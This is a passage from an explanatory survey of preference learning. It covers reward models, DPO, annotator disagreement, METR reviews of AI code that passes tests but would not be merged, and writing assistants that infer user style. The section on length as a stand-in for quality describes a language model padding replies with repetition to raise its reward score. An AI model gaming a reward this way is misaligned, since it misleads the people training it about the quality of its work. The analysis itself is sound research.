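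Other systems also combine words with movements. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark irrelevant features, and examines the demonstrations when an instruction is ambiguous. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections with remarks. In its simulated driving task, steering away from a traffic cone also takes the car out of the middle of its lane, so the correction alone doesn't show whether the person wanted to avoid the cone or leave the middle of the lane. A version that learned only from the remarks did almost as well as the full system, which suggests that the remarks provided most of the information needed to tell the two explanations apart.

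### Rules people follow and rules they state

However, people may not be able to state all the rules they follow. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, compared the rules that 35 people stated with the rules that a program inferred from how the same people packed a box. The participants saw eight finished arrangements of red, green and blue objects, which the researchers designed to follow 12 rules. They then made eight arrangements of their own with the same patterns, described the patterns in plain words, and wrote them in a formal language they had just learned.

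The program first finds every rule that holds in all of a person's arrangements, such as "every red object touches another red object". Many such rules could hold by accident, so it checks them against arrangements made without the rules. Like the robot's own movement in a correction, these arrangements show what might have happened without the person's aim.

For example, suppose a person places three red objects in each of eight arrangements, and all 24 follow a certain rule. If half of randomly placed objects follow the rule, the chance that all 24 would follow it by accident is 0.5²⁴, or about one in 17 million, so the program keeps the rule. If 95% of randomly placed objects follow it, the chance is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. This is above the program's 5% limit, so it discards the rule.

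| Rules | Inferred from arrangements | Stated in plain words | Stated in the formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 100% of people | 94% | 80–86% |
| 4–6 | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| 7–9 | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| 10–12 | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

A computer then made one new arrangement from the rules inferred for each person and another from the rules that person had written in the formal language. Participants generally agreed that the first matched the patterns in their own arrangements and disagreed that the second did. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that demonstrations captured people's intentions better than their statements did.

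The comparison with the formal language is a little unfair, since participants had only just learned it. The plain descriptions are a better test, although the researchers had to judge which rules each description covered. Almost nobody mentioned rules 10 to 12, but most people's arrangements followed them. Those people may have intended the rules without putting them into words, or they may have followed them without noticing, by making their boxes look like the examples.

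Comparing the arrangements with random ones rules out chance but not this kind of copying. For 15 of the participants, the program used arrangements that other people had made before seeing any examples, which should also help to exclude ordinary packing habits. Participants rated the results about equally well. But they were judging whether an arrangement matched the patterns in their own, and people can recognise a pattern they never meant to create.

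A better test would show each participant a new arrangement that broke only rule 10, and ask whether it was acceptable. Someone who had intended the rule should object, even if they couldn't say exactly what was wrong, while someone who had only copied the look of the examples might not mind.

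## Language models trained on pairs of acceptable answers

A preference pair gives a language model two answers to the same request, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, much as a person correcting a robot gives it a better movement to compare with its own. For example, a model might write two solutions to 3(x + 1) = 15, and an annotator (a person who judges answers) might choose the one that divides first over the one that distributes. Both reach x = 4, so the annotator must have had a reason other than correctness, or none, and the model usually gets only the label.

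### Turning choices into scores

Developers usually interpret these labels with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a request x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

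Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 2 points more than the other wins 88% of the time. This is the Boltzmann choice rule again, with two options and a temperature of 1.

A reward model is a neural network that learns the scores. It takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers train it to make this loss as small as possible, where y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and the sum runs over all the pairs:

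loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if both answers have the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Once the reward model predicts people's choices well enough, developers use its scores to train a language model, which generates many answers and becomes more likely to give the high-scoring ones.

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 to do without the separate reward model. They started from the usual goal of this training, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from the original model. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and let β set how much straying costs. The best model for that goal gives the answer with probability

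π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the request, so it disappears when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The loss for a pair then needs only the probabilities from the two language models:

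−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))).

Suppose β is 0.2, and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference in reward is 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.28, and the predicted preference rises from 0.50 to 0.57. The prediction would be the same if the chosen answer's probability halved while the rejected one's fell to an eighth. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by making the rejected answer less likely, even if the chosen one also becomes less likely.

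### What cancels and what stays mixed together

Other terms cancel besides Z(x). Suppose annotators give every correct answer a bonus of 5 points. If both answers are correct, the bonus doesn't affect the choice, and the labels would look the same if it were zero or negative. The model is thus consistent with Lipton's point that something true of both sides can't explain a choice between them. Correctness can still matter indirectly, for instance if annotators like short answers only when they are correct. In DPO, any opening words that the two answers share also cancel, because they change both log ratios by the same amount.

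Other properties don't cancel but always occur together. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of clarity and brevity, and the chosen answer is always one unit clearer and one unit shorter. The labels then can't show which property the annotators cared about:

| Weights for clarity and brevity | Chance of choosing an answer that is clearer and shorter | Chance of choosing an answer that is clearer but longer |
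|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines connectivity, a measure of how well a set of pairs can separate such explanations. When the score is a weighted sum, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how the differences between paired answers vary together.

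In the example, if clarity and brevity vary equally and independently in future answers, connectivity is 1 minus the absolute value of the average product of the two differences. If the clearer answer is always shorter, that product is always 1, so connectivity is 0 and no amount of data will separate the weights. If the clearer answer is longer in one pair out of ten, the average product is 0.8 and connectivity is 0.2. If it is longer in half of the pairs, connectivity is 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error in predicted score differences. The bound is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it is five times as large at 0.2 as at 1.

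They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general requests from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Two datasets focused on safety had low connectivity to the test requests and gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. A third, SHP, had the highest connectivity and gave 78.4%. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2%, with lower connectivity than SHP but bigger differences between the scores. These results fit the theory, but they cover only four datasets, and the test labels came from another reward model.

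One more of their results helps to explain what a score means. If the chosen and rejected answers to a request are statistically independent of each other, the score that fits best is

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of finding the answer among the chosen and the rejected ones. An answer that is 7.4 times as common among the chosen ones gets a score of 2, whatever made the annotators choose it. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may fit badly when someone produces the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent. An expert who improves a learner's solution does exactly that.

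### Training on two correct solutions

When developers use preference pairs to teach mathematical reasoning, they usually pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much that matters. They had the language model Nemotron-4B attempt each of 3,500 maths problems several times, and paired its solutions in all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. They then used DPO to train a larger model, Nemotron-8B, on each set of pairs.

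| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Maths score (%) | Science score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Correct | Correct | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.63 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 71.9 | 57.09 |

Every combination raised Nemotron-8B's maths score slightly from about 71.1%, even the one that trained it to prefer wrong answers to right ones. In science, all four models matched or beat the original, and the two trained to avoid incorrect solutions did slightly better than the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to what the model learns but isn't the main part, and that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning.

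The pairs in which both solutions are correct come closest to the case of a teacher who divides where the pupil distributed. But Nemotron-4B generated both solutions and no person judged them, so the gain can't have come from inferring an expert's intention. Lee and colleagues don't say how they decided which of two correct solutions to mark as chosen. If they decided at random, the labels carried no information about quality. If they followed a rule, such as choosing the longer solution, the model may have learned that rule.

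The gains may also be partly an artefact of how the models were selected. Lee and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that performed best. When scores vary by chance, the best of several versions will tend to beat the original model even if training has not improved it. A useful control would be to swap the chosen and rejected labels in the correct-correct pairs and train again. If the labels mattered, one labelling should work better than the other.

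Another of their experiments gives better evidence that a model can learn something from comparing solutions that it doesn't learn from copying them. They trained Nemotron-8B on solutions from two models that are weaker at maths, s1-7B and s1-3B, which score 80% and 61% on a benchmark where Nemotron-8B scores 91%. They paired the solutions and always marked the one from s1-7B as chosen, without checking the answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the s1-7B solutions made Nemotron-8B worse. DPO on the pairs made it better, by about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. So a model can benefit from the difference between two solutions even when its own are usually better than both.

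To find out which differences helped, Lee and colleagues had a language model rate solutions from s1-32B and s1-3B on five qualities, then trained Nemotron-8B on the pairs with the widest gap in each quality. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable quality to select by was step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before). However, the 1,000 pairs with the widest gaps in step coherence overlapped by 87% with the 1,000 pairs with the widest gaps in strategy coherence (whether the overall plan is sensible). As with clarity and brevity, it is hard to say which of the two the model learned from.

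### Two competent pieces of writing

Creative writing often has no right answer to check. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can predict which of two pieces experts prefer when neither contains obvious errors. Twenty language models wrote poems, stories, speeches, advertisements and other texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant good enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

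Four conventional reward models, which output only a score, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before judging ranged from 50.3% to 81.8%.

Ying and colleagues conclude that current training methods mostly teach reward models to detect errors, and that judging style may require explicit reasoning. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. The 81.8% is one model's score in English, and the other two reward models of that kind never scored above 63%. Among the general language models, those that reason before answering did no better than the rest.

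The low scores may also reflect the reward models' training data more than the limits of what they could learn. One of those models was specialised for mathematics. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories labelled with Reddit users' preferences. Their Bradley-Terry reward models reached 78% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 73% for the best general language model they tried. A plain Bradley-Terry model can therefore learn a good deal about people's taste in stories from enough examples. However, Reddit votes are a rougher measure than expert judgement because they also depend on when someone posted a story and who saw it.

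The pairs in WritingPreferenceBench are also less evenly matched than its design suggests. The median scores for chosen and rejected texts were 3 and 2 in English, and 3 and 1 in Chinese. A score of 1 meant formulaic writing with significant flaws, so many of the rejected Chinese texts weren't competent. The researchers excluded pairs with large differences in length, but the lengths of the chosen English texts still varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

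Ying and colleagues also emphasize how unevenly models performed across genres. One reward model picked the preferred text in 18% of the Chinese poetry pairs and another in 82%. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests there were only 11 pairs, too few to conclude much about any one model.

### Length and manner as stand-ins for quality

A reward model only has to predict which answer people will choose, so it can rely on any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answer. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, studied this with a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Ten language models trained to predict these choices from the text alone all scored below 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple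 measurements (the reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the request, and whether it was a refusal) raised the best score to 0.84.

This suggests that such measurements contain information about people's choices that the models hadn't extracted from the text. It doesn't show that people chose a reply because it was long, since each measurement had only a weak effect by itself and a longer reply may have answered more of the question. Oprea and Bâra warn that reward models can learn to favour length or politeness regardless of content.

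The confusion does little harm when the reward model only predicts choices between replies like those it learned from, but it matters more when developers train a language model to earn high scores. Suppose people prefer thorough replies, thorough replies are usually longer, and the reward model has learned to add 1 point for every 100 words. A language model can then add 200 words of repetition to a reply and raise the predicted chance that people will prefer it to the original from 0.50 to 0.88. To prevent this, developers could ask annotators to compare some replies with padded versions of the same replies. If people reject the padding, the reward model can no longer use length as a substitute for thoroughness.

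### Annotators who want different things

Most preference datasets combine the choices of many people. Oprea and Bâra point out that some annotators value detailed explanations, while others prefer a strict refusal or a helpful change of subject. The Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from indecision. If 88% of annotators always choose the shorter answer and 12% always choose the longer one, the reward model learns the same scores as it would from a single person who chooses the shorter answer 88% of the time. If the annotators are evenly divided, both answers get the same score, as they would if nobody cared about length.

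Disagreement can also produce choices that no set of scores fits. Suppose three annotators rank a short answer, a clear one and a thorough one:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | short | clear | thorough |
| Annotator 2 | clear | thorough | short |
| Annotator 3 | thorough | short | clear |

Two of the three annotators prefer the short answer to the clear one, two prefer the clear answer to the thorough one, and two prefer the thorough answer to the short one. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Pukdee and colleagues show that in cases like this, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed choices. Here, all three answers get the same score, even though no annotator ranks them equally.

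Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping only pairs on which most annotators agree, as Ying and colleagues did. This makes the labels more reliable but removes evidence of minority tastes, and an expert's sound but unusual preference would look like noise.

Annotators may also be trying to teach. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who knew a system would learn from their answers sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil a norm they approved of. These people chose something they wouldn't have chosen for themselves, as did the participants who looped over safe tiles to show that the tiles were safe.

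Developers could learn more by asking annotators to write down their reasons. Suppose a reward model gives equal probability to the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), meaning the annotator cares only about clarity or only about brevity. More pairs in which the chosen answer is both clearer and shorter leave those probabilities equal. But suppose someone who cares about clarity would write "it's clearer" 80% of the time, and someone who cares about brevity would write it 30% of the time, perhaps out of politeness. One such comment raises the probability of (2, 0) from 0.50 to 0.73, and three independent ones raise it to 0.95.

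That calculation assumes people know why they chose one answer over the other. In the box-packing experiment, most people's arrangements followed some rules that almost nobody mentioned, so a written reason may leave out part of the actual reason. Comments are probably most useful alongside pairs in which different reasons would favor different answers, because the comments and choices can then be checked against each other.

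### The question annotators answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a question's wording changes people's choices even when they all know the same reward function. Participants learned the rules of a driving game in which each move took away 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50. They then compared pairs of short paths that showed only part of a journey.

People can compare such paths in more than one way. Suppose a car starts 10 moves from its destination. One path goes two moves further away and collects a coin, for a total of −1 point. The other goes two moves closer, for a total of −2. Someone who compares the paths by their total points, which researchers call the partial return, should slightly prefer the path with the coin, choosing it 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula.

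Someone who judges by regret considers how much worse each path is than the best possible play. If there are no other coins, a driver who continues perfectly finishes with 37 points after taking the coin and 40 after going straight towards the destination. The person judging by regret chooses the path with the coin only 5% of the time. An algorithm that assumed this person was adding up points would infer from these choices that they disliked coins or enjoyed losing points by moving.

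Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked three groups of nine people different questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Compared with the neutral first question, asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards the partial return. Asking about decision-making moved them towards regret, but this shift could be due to chance. In both cases, an algorithm that assumed the matching way of choosing more often learned a reward function that led to nearly perfect play.

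Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the car to a random place, the researchers asked another group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider where each path was likely to lead. Instead, the clearest change was towards regret.

The groups were small and compared routes, not text. The researchers also note that the different ways of choosing largely coincide when a language model gives one complete answer, since there is nothing later to consider. But an annotator might well choose differently when asked which answer is more helpful than when asked which is better written. A developer who doesn't know which question the annotators had in mind can misread their choices.

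People's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want. In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid. The person prefers a path that goes left because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. A learner that assumed this belief was correct would infer that the person likes the left side of the grid.

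Marklund and Van Roy instead add the rewards on each path to the person's estimate of what will follow, and learn the two parts separately. They prove that, under their assumptions, this recovers the person's goal even when the estimate is wrong. An annotator who chooses the solution that divides first may likewise want a short solution and wrongly believe that dividing first is always shorter. A model that learned only to divide first would copy the annotator's mistake along with the preference.

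### Code that passes its tests

Software makes it easier to see what a correctness test leaves out, because developers often write automatic tests for code and then have another person review it. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready for the projects to use.

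All four solutions that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and two had other problems such as code that was hard to read or maintain. One also had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that fixing a passing solution would take a person 26 minutes on average.

One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a string without splitting an emoji. The model's version passed all the tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the human one. But it was longer, included unnecessary checks, and used new code to count the characters although the project already had a function for that.

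The reason the human's version differed isn't always clear. In another task, the model's function returned the list it had processed, while the human's returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify a return value, and the tests didn't check it. METR's reviewer noted that returning the list is useful because it lets programmers chain operations. The human developer may have had a reason not to return it, or may never have considered doing so.

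METR's own staff did those reviews. For its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three other open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without being told who had written them. The solutions came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have turned down about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

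The adjustment was necessary because, when the maintainers reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had already accepted, they would have accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these solutions 90% of the way to acceptable, so most of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. A model that treated every rejection as evidence of a principle would therefore learn partly from one reviewer's taste or mood.

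The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the project. Those rejections were about correctness, because the tests had missed a real mistake. Other solutions worked but were too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. These rejections resemble a teacher's preference between two correct methods. METR had told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, so they were more lenient than usual in that respect.

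METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more recent ones may do better.

A developer could turn each such case into a preference pair, with the human's code as the chosen answer and the model's as the rejected one. In the emoji task, the human's version was shorter and also used the project's existing function. A model trained on pairs like this might learn to reuse existing functions, or it might only learn to write less code. The developer could find out which by testing it on a task where calling the existing function takes more lines than writing a new one. A maintainer who wants to fix each bug in only one place would still prefer the call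 to the existing function.

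## Writing assistants that compare their draft with the user's text

A preference pair shows a language model which of two answers someone chose, but usually not why. A writing assistant can write down its guess about the reason. The user can then read and correct the guess, and the assistant can check it against other things the user has written.

An everyday piece of writing, such as an email, is correct if it contains the right information and achieves its purpose, and dozens of different drafts could do that. Current models can usually write an acceptable email, but often not the one the user would have written.

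### One email, drafted three times

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PROSE. The assistant writes its own version of a text, compares it with the user's, and states what the user seems to prefer. It then writes a new version that follows those preferences and compares again.

Suppose Maya has to move a meeting with Tom from Thursday to Friday at 10 because the heating in their room has broken. She also wants Tom to bring the budget figures. She writes:

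> Hi Tom, Can we meet on Friday at 10 instead of Thursday? Our room has no heating. Could you bring the budget figures? Thanks, Maya

The assistant works from the same facts:

| Preferences stated so far | The assistant's draft |
|---|---|
| None | Dear Tom, I hope you are well. As the heating in our room has broken down, I would like to move Thursday's meeting to Friday at 10. Please bring the budget figures. Kind regards, Maya |
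| Be informal; leave out pleasantries | Hi Tom, The heating's broken in our room, so let's move Thursday's meeting to Friday at 10. Please bring the budget figures. Thanks, Maya |
| Be informal; leave out pleasantries; put the request before the reason; phrase requests as questions | Hi Tom, Could we move Thursday's meeting to Friday at 10? The heating's broken in our room. Could you bring the budget figures? Thanks, Maya |

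The formal tone of the first draft is so noticeable that the assistant may overlook the order of the sentences. The order is easier to notice once the tone is right. The assistant stops when it finds nothing to change in a comparison, when the two texts match exactly, or after five rounds.

It then splits its descriptions into separate preferences and checks each one against similar texts that Maya wrote earlier. A language model scores how well each text supports the preference, from −2 (strongly contradicts it) to 2 (strongly confirms it), and the assistant drops any preference whose average is too low. The threshold was between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the model. Suppose the assistant has seen one similar email:

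> Hi Priya, Please send me the signed form by noon. The office closes early today. Thanks, Maya

This email is informal, has no pleasantries and puts the request first, so those three preferences might each score 2. But Maya didn't phrase the request as a question, so the preference for doing that scores −2 and the assistant drops it. When Maya next needs an email, the assistant merges the preferences it inferred from up to three similar texts and adds them to its instructions.

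"Phrase requests as questions" was false as a general rule, but Maya may follow a narrower one. Perhaps she asked Tom because changing the day was a favour, and told Priya because the form was overdue. If so, the check discarded part of a real preference. In one of Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' examples, the program similarly discarded "Use rhetorical questions sparingly" because the user asked them more often than that. The user did like rhetorical questions, and only the word "sparingly" was wrong.

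The check also can't distinguish a preference from a habit. "Thanks" would pass whether Maya chose it to sound friendly or just ends every email with it.

### Three assumptions about why the texts differ

PROSE builds on CIPHER, a method from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). In CIPHER, the user edits the assistant's draft instead of writing a separate text. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER keeps the preferences it used for the draft. Otherwise it asks a language model once which preference best explains the edits, without redrafting or checking other texts. For the next text, it looks up the preferences it inferred from the most similar earlier ones.

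Looking up similar texts matters because people write differently to a friend and to a manager. In a test with 200 summaries, simulated users made 48,269 edits to the drafts of an assistant that learned nothing, where an edit is a word or part of a word added, removed or replaced. The best version of CIPHER reduced this to 32,974. But the drafts of an assistant that kept inferring a single preference for every kind of document needed 57,915 edits, more than those of the assistant that learned nothing. Like the pupil who learns "always divide first", it applied a preference where the user had a different one.

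Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, don't look for a reason at all. Their method, DITTO, trains a language model on a handful of texts from one person. It ranks the person's texts above all the model's drafts, and later drafts above earlier ones:

user's texts ≥ latest drafts ≥ … ≥ first drafts.

Preference training then uses pairs from this ranking. If a user supplies four emails and the model writes ten drafts of each, a single round gives 40 pairs in which the user's email is the chosen answer. The model then writes new drafts, and the ranking grows.

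| Method | What the user provides | Assumed reason for the difference | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Edits to a draft | A preference drove every edit | Corrections of mistakes; faults the user leaves in |
| PROSE | A separate text | A preference that also shows in similar texts | Habits; preferences that depend on the situation |
| DITTO | A few texts, separate or edited | The user's way of writing is the best available, so every draft is worse | Slips and accidents in the user's texts |

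DITTO makes a stronger assumption than coactive learning, where a person's push only has to improve the robot's movement. CIPHER's assumption is also doubtful, because some edits correct facts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI-written drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, and they reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. One participant changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call", and a program that attributed every edit to style could have inferred that this person liked longer phrases.

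### Why PROSE doesn't learn from edits

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on PRELUDE, a benchmark they created in which a simulated user edits only the drafts it judges unacceptable. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues replaced PRELUDE with a new benchmark, PLUME, in which the user writes every text separately.

One of their reasons is that users don't edit an acceptable draft, so the assistant learns nothing from it. A draft that satisfies 65% of someone's preferences may get the same response as a perfect one. If Maya had accepted the assistant's second draft because it was good enough to send, the assistant would not have learned that she puts the request first.

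Their other reason is that a draft influences what the user writes. In their example, an assistant wrongly predicts that a user prefers a question-and-answer style, and summarises an encyclopedia article on hot dogs under headings such as "What is a hot dog?" The simulated user's real preference is a style for young children. It rewrites the sentences in simpler words and calls the hot dog "yummy", but leaves the questions in place. When the same simulated user summarises the article without seeing a draft, its summary contains no questions. An assistant that learned from the edited version would therefore treat the remaining questions as evidence that its prediction was right.

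Baumler and colleagues found a similar effect in real people, using a program that measures how similar two texts are in style. Editing made the drafts more like the texts that participants had written alone, but the edited drafts were still closer to AI writing. The program may have underestimated the resemblance to participants' own writing, because they wrote about different things in the two conditions. The participants didn't seem to notice the difference, and rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as their unassisted writing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) also reports that when people could edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected.

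When the assistant and the user write separate texts, counting the edits between them doesn't work as a measure of success. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues show this with two haikus about hot dogs and one plain sentence. Both haikus follow the same instruction and the sentence doesn't, yet turning the first haiku into the second takes 17 changes, while turning it into the sentence takes 16. They therefore had a language model judge how clearly each text showed each of the user's preferences.

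Writing everything separately also defeats the purpose of having an assistant. Emails that the user sent before getting the assistant could help, as long as the program can work out what facts the user started from. But people may not want an assistant to write the way they write alone. After Baumler and colleagues' experiment, 58 of the 81 participants said they would prefer to edit AI drafts in future, even for texts where personal style mattered. Someone who writes short emails because typing is tedious might like an assistant to write longer ones.

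### What improved the writing

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE with four language models as the assistant. Nine simulated users, five for summaries and four for emails, each supplied five texts. In the table, 0 is the score of an assistant that knew nothing about the user, and 100 is the score of one that received the user's true preferences.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER, adapted to learn from separate texts | 40 |
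| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's instructions | 61 |
| PROSE with only the user's text | 58 |
| PROSE with the user's text and the assistant's first draft | 62 |
| The same, over several rounds | 70 |
| A new draft in each round, without the final check | 71 |
| Full PROSE | 73 |
| The user's texts as examples in the prompt | 84 |
| Examples and PROSE together | 88 |

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report a 33% improvement over CIPHER, which is the difference between 40 and 73. CIPHER's approach reaches 61 when the language model is given better-written instructions, so about 21 of those 33 points come from the instructions. On PRELUDE, the older benchmark, PROSE was clearly better than CIPHER at summaries but almost level with it at emails.

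The individual steps of PROSE add less. Comparing the user's text with the assistant's first draft added 3.8 points, allowing several rounds added 7.8, and writing a new draft in each round added 3.2. Checking the preferences against other texts added only 1.7, about the size of the uncertainty in the scores. Most of the preferences this check removed were harmless. Some, such as "be concise and direct", described what the model would have done anyway, and others fitted only one document, so the assistant ignored them elsewhere.

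A single comparison with its own draft didn't help GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models. GPT-4o may not have needed to see a draft to predict how it would normally write. Redrafting after each new description did help, as it shows the model whether its description produces the right kind of text. DITTO also benefits from fresh drafts. In Shaikh and colleagues' tests, its win rate against other versions was 70% when the model wrote new drafts during training and 57% when all the drafts came from the start.

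Including the user's texts in the prompt as examples worked better on average than describing the user's preferences in words, though GPT-4o did about equally well with either. Combining the two improved on examples alone by about 4 points on average across the four models, and by 9 points for GPT-4o, the largest gain reported. Examples were better at conveying a text's format, such as a tweet, and descriptions its tone, such as sharp criticism. A description also takes up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the examples do, and the user can edit it.

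The descriptions improved much less than the writing. A language model rated their similarity to the true preferences from 0 to 4, and PROSE averaged 1.49, compared with 1.46 for the better version of CIPHER. The difference was larger with GPT-4o, at about 1.9 against 1.6. One simulated user's preferences included writing in the style of a tweet, and the assistant's descriptions mentioned one or two hashtags and some emojis. These rules help produce something that looks like a tweet, but they don't include the purpose of the hashtags.

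The same is true of Maya's emails. "Put the request before the reason" is a policy, and it would match what she writes in any number of similar emails. Her intention may be to help busy colleagues who read only the first line. A good test would be an email to someone who doesn't know the project and needs some background to understand the request. Maya would probably explain first, while an assistant that had learned only the policy would still open with the request.

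### Simulated users and people

PLUME's simulated users were unusually easy to understand. GPT-4o played all of them and was told to heavily emphasise a preset list of four preferences. One list was to use a step-by-step structure, include a simile, write "&" instead of "and", and write in the style of a children's book. The researchers chose preferences that differed from the models' usual behaviour and overlapped as little as possible. Each user therefore had a correct set of preferences that was already written down. Real people may have preferences that are vague or hard to name, and may do some things for no reason. GPT-4o also judged the results and was one of the four assistants, so the scores may partly reflect how well its output suits its own judgement.

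Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked 16 people to compare some of the finished texts. The participants preferred PROSE with examples to examples alone 69% of the time, and to CIPHER 92% of the time. These preferences support the automatic scores, but the texts imitated simulated users, so the participants weren't judging whether an assistant had understood their own preferences.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports the same kind of experiment with both simulated and human users. An assistant summarised articles, the user edited the summaries for an assigned audience, and the assistant tried to learn from the edits. One version of the assistant used earlier summaries and their edits as examples. Another kept a list of inferred preferences, as CIPHER and PROSE do.

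With simulated users, after just one example, both versions needed fewer edits than an assistant that learned nothing, and then they stopped improving. With people, the version that saw examples didn't improve significantly over ten summaries. The version with a list did, but all eight people who used it seemed to have just cut sentences, with little or no rephrasing. Gröner and Chiou suspect that slow loading times drove away the more careful participants, and conclude that neither version provided any real benefit.

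The people's edits also differed from the simulated ones. Their summaries for children averaged 88 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 157 for the simulated users. GPT-4o's style was more extreme and more consistent, which made it easier to learn. In one case the assistant correctly noted that a participant had "shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries didn't get shorter because the note didn't include the length of either version.

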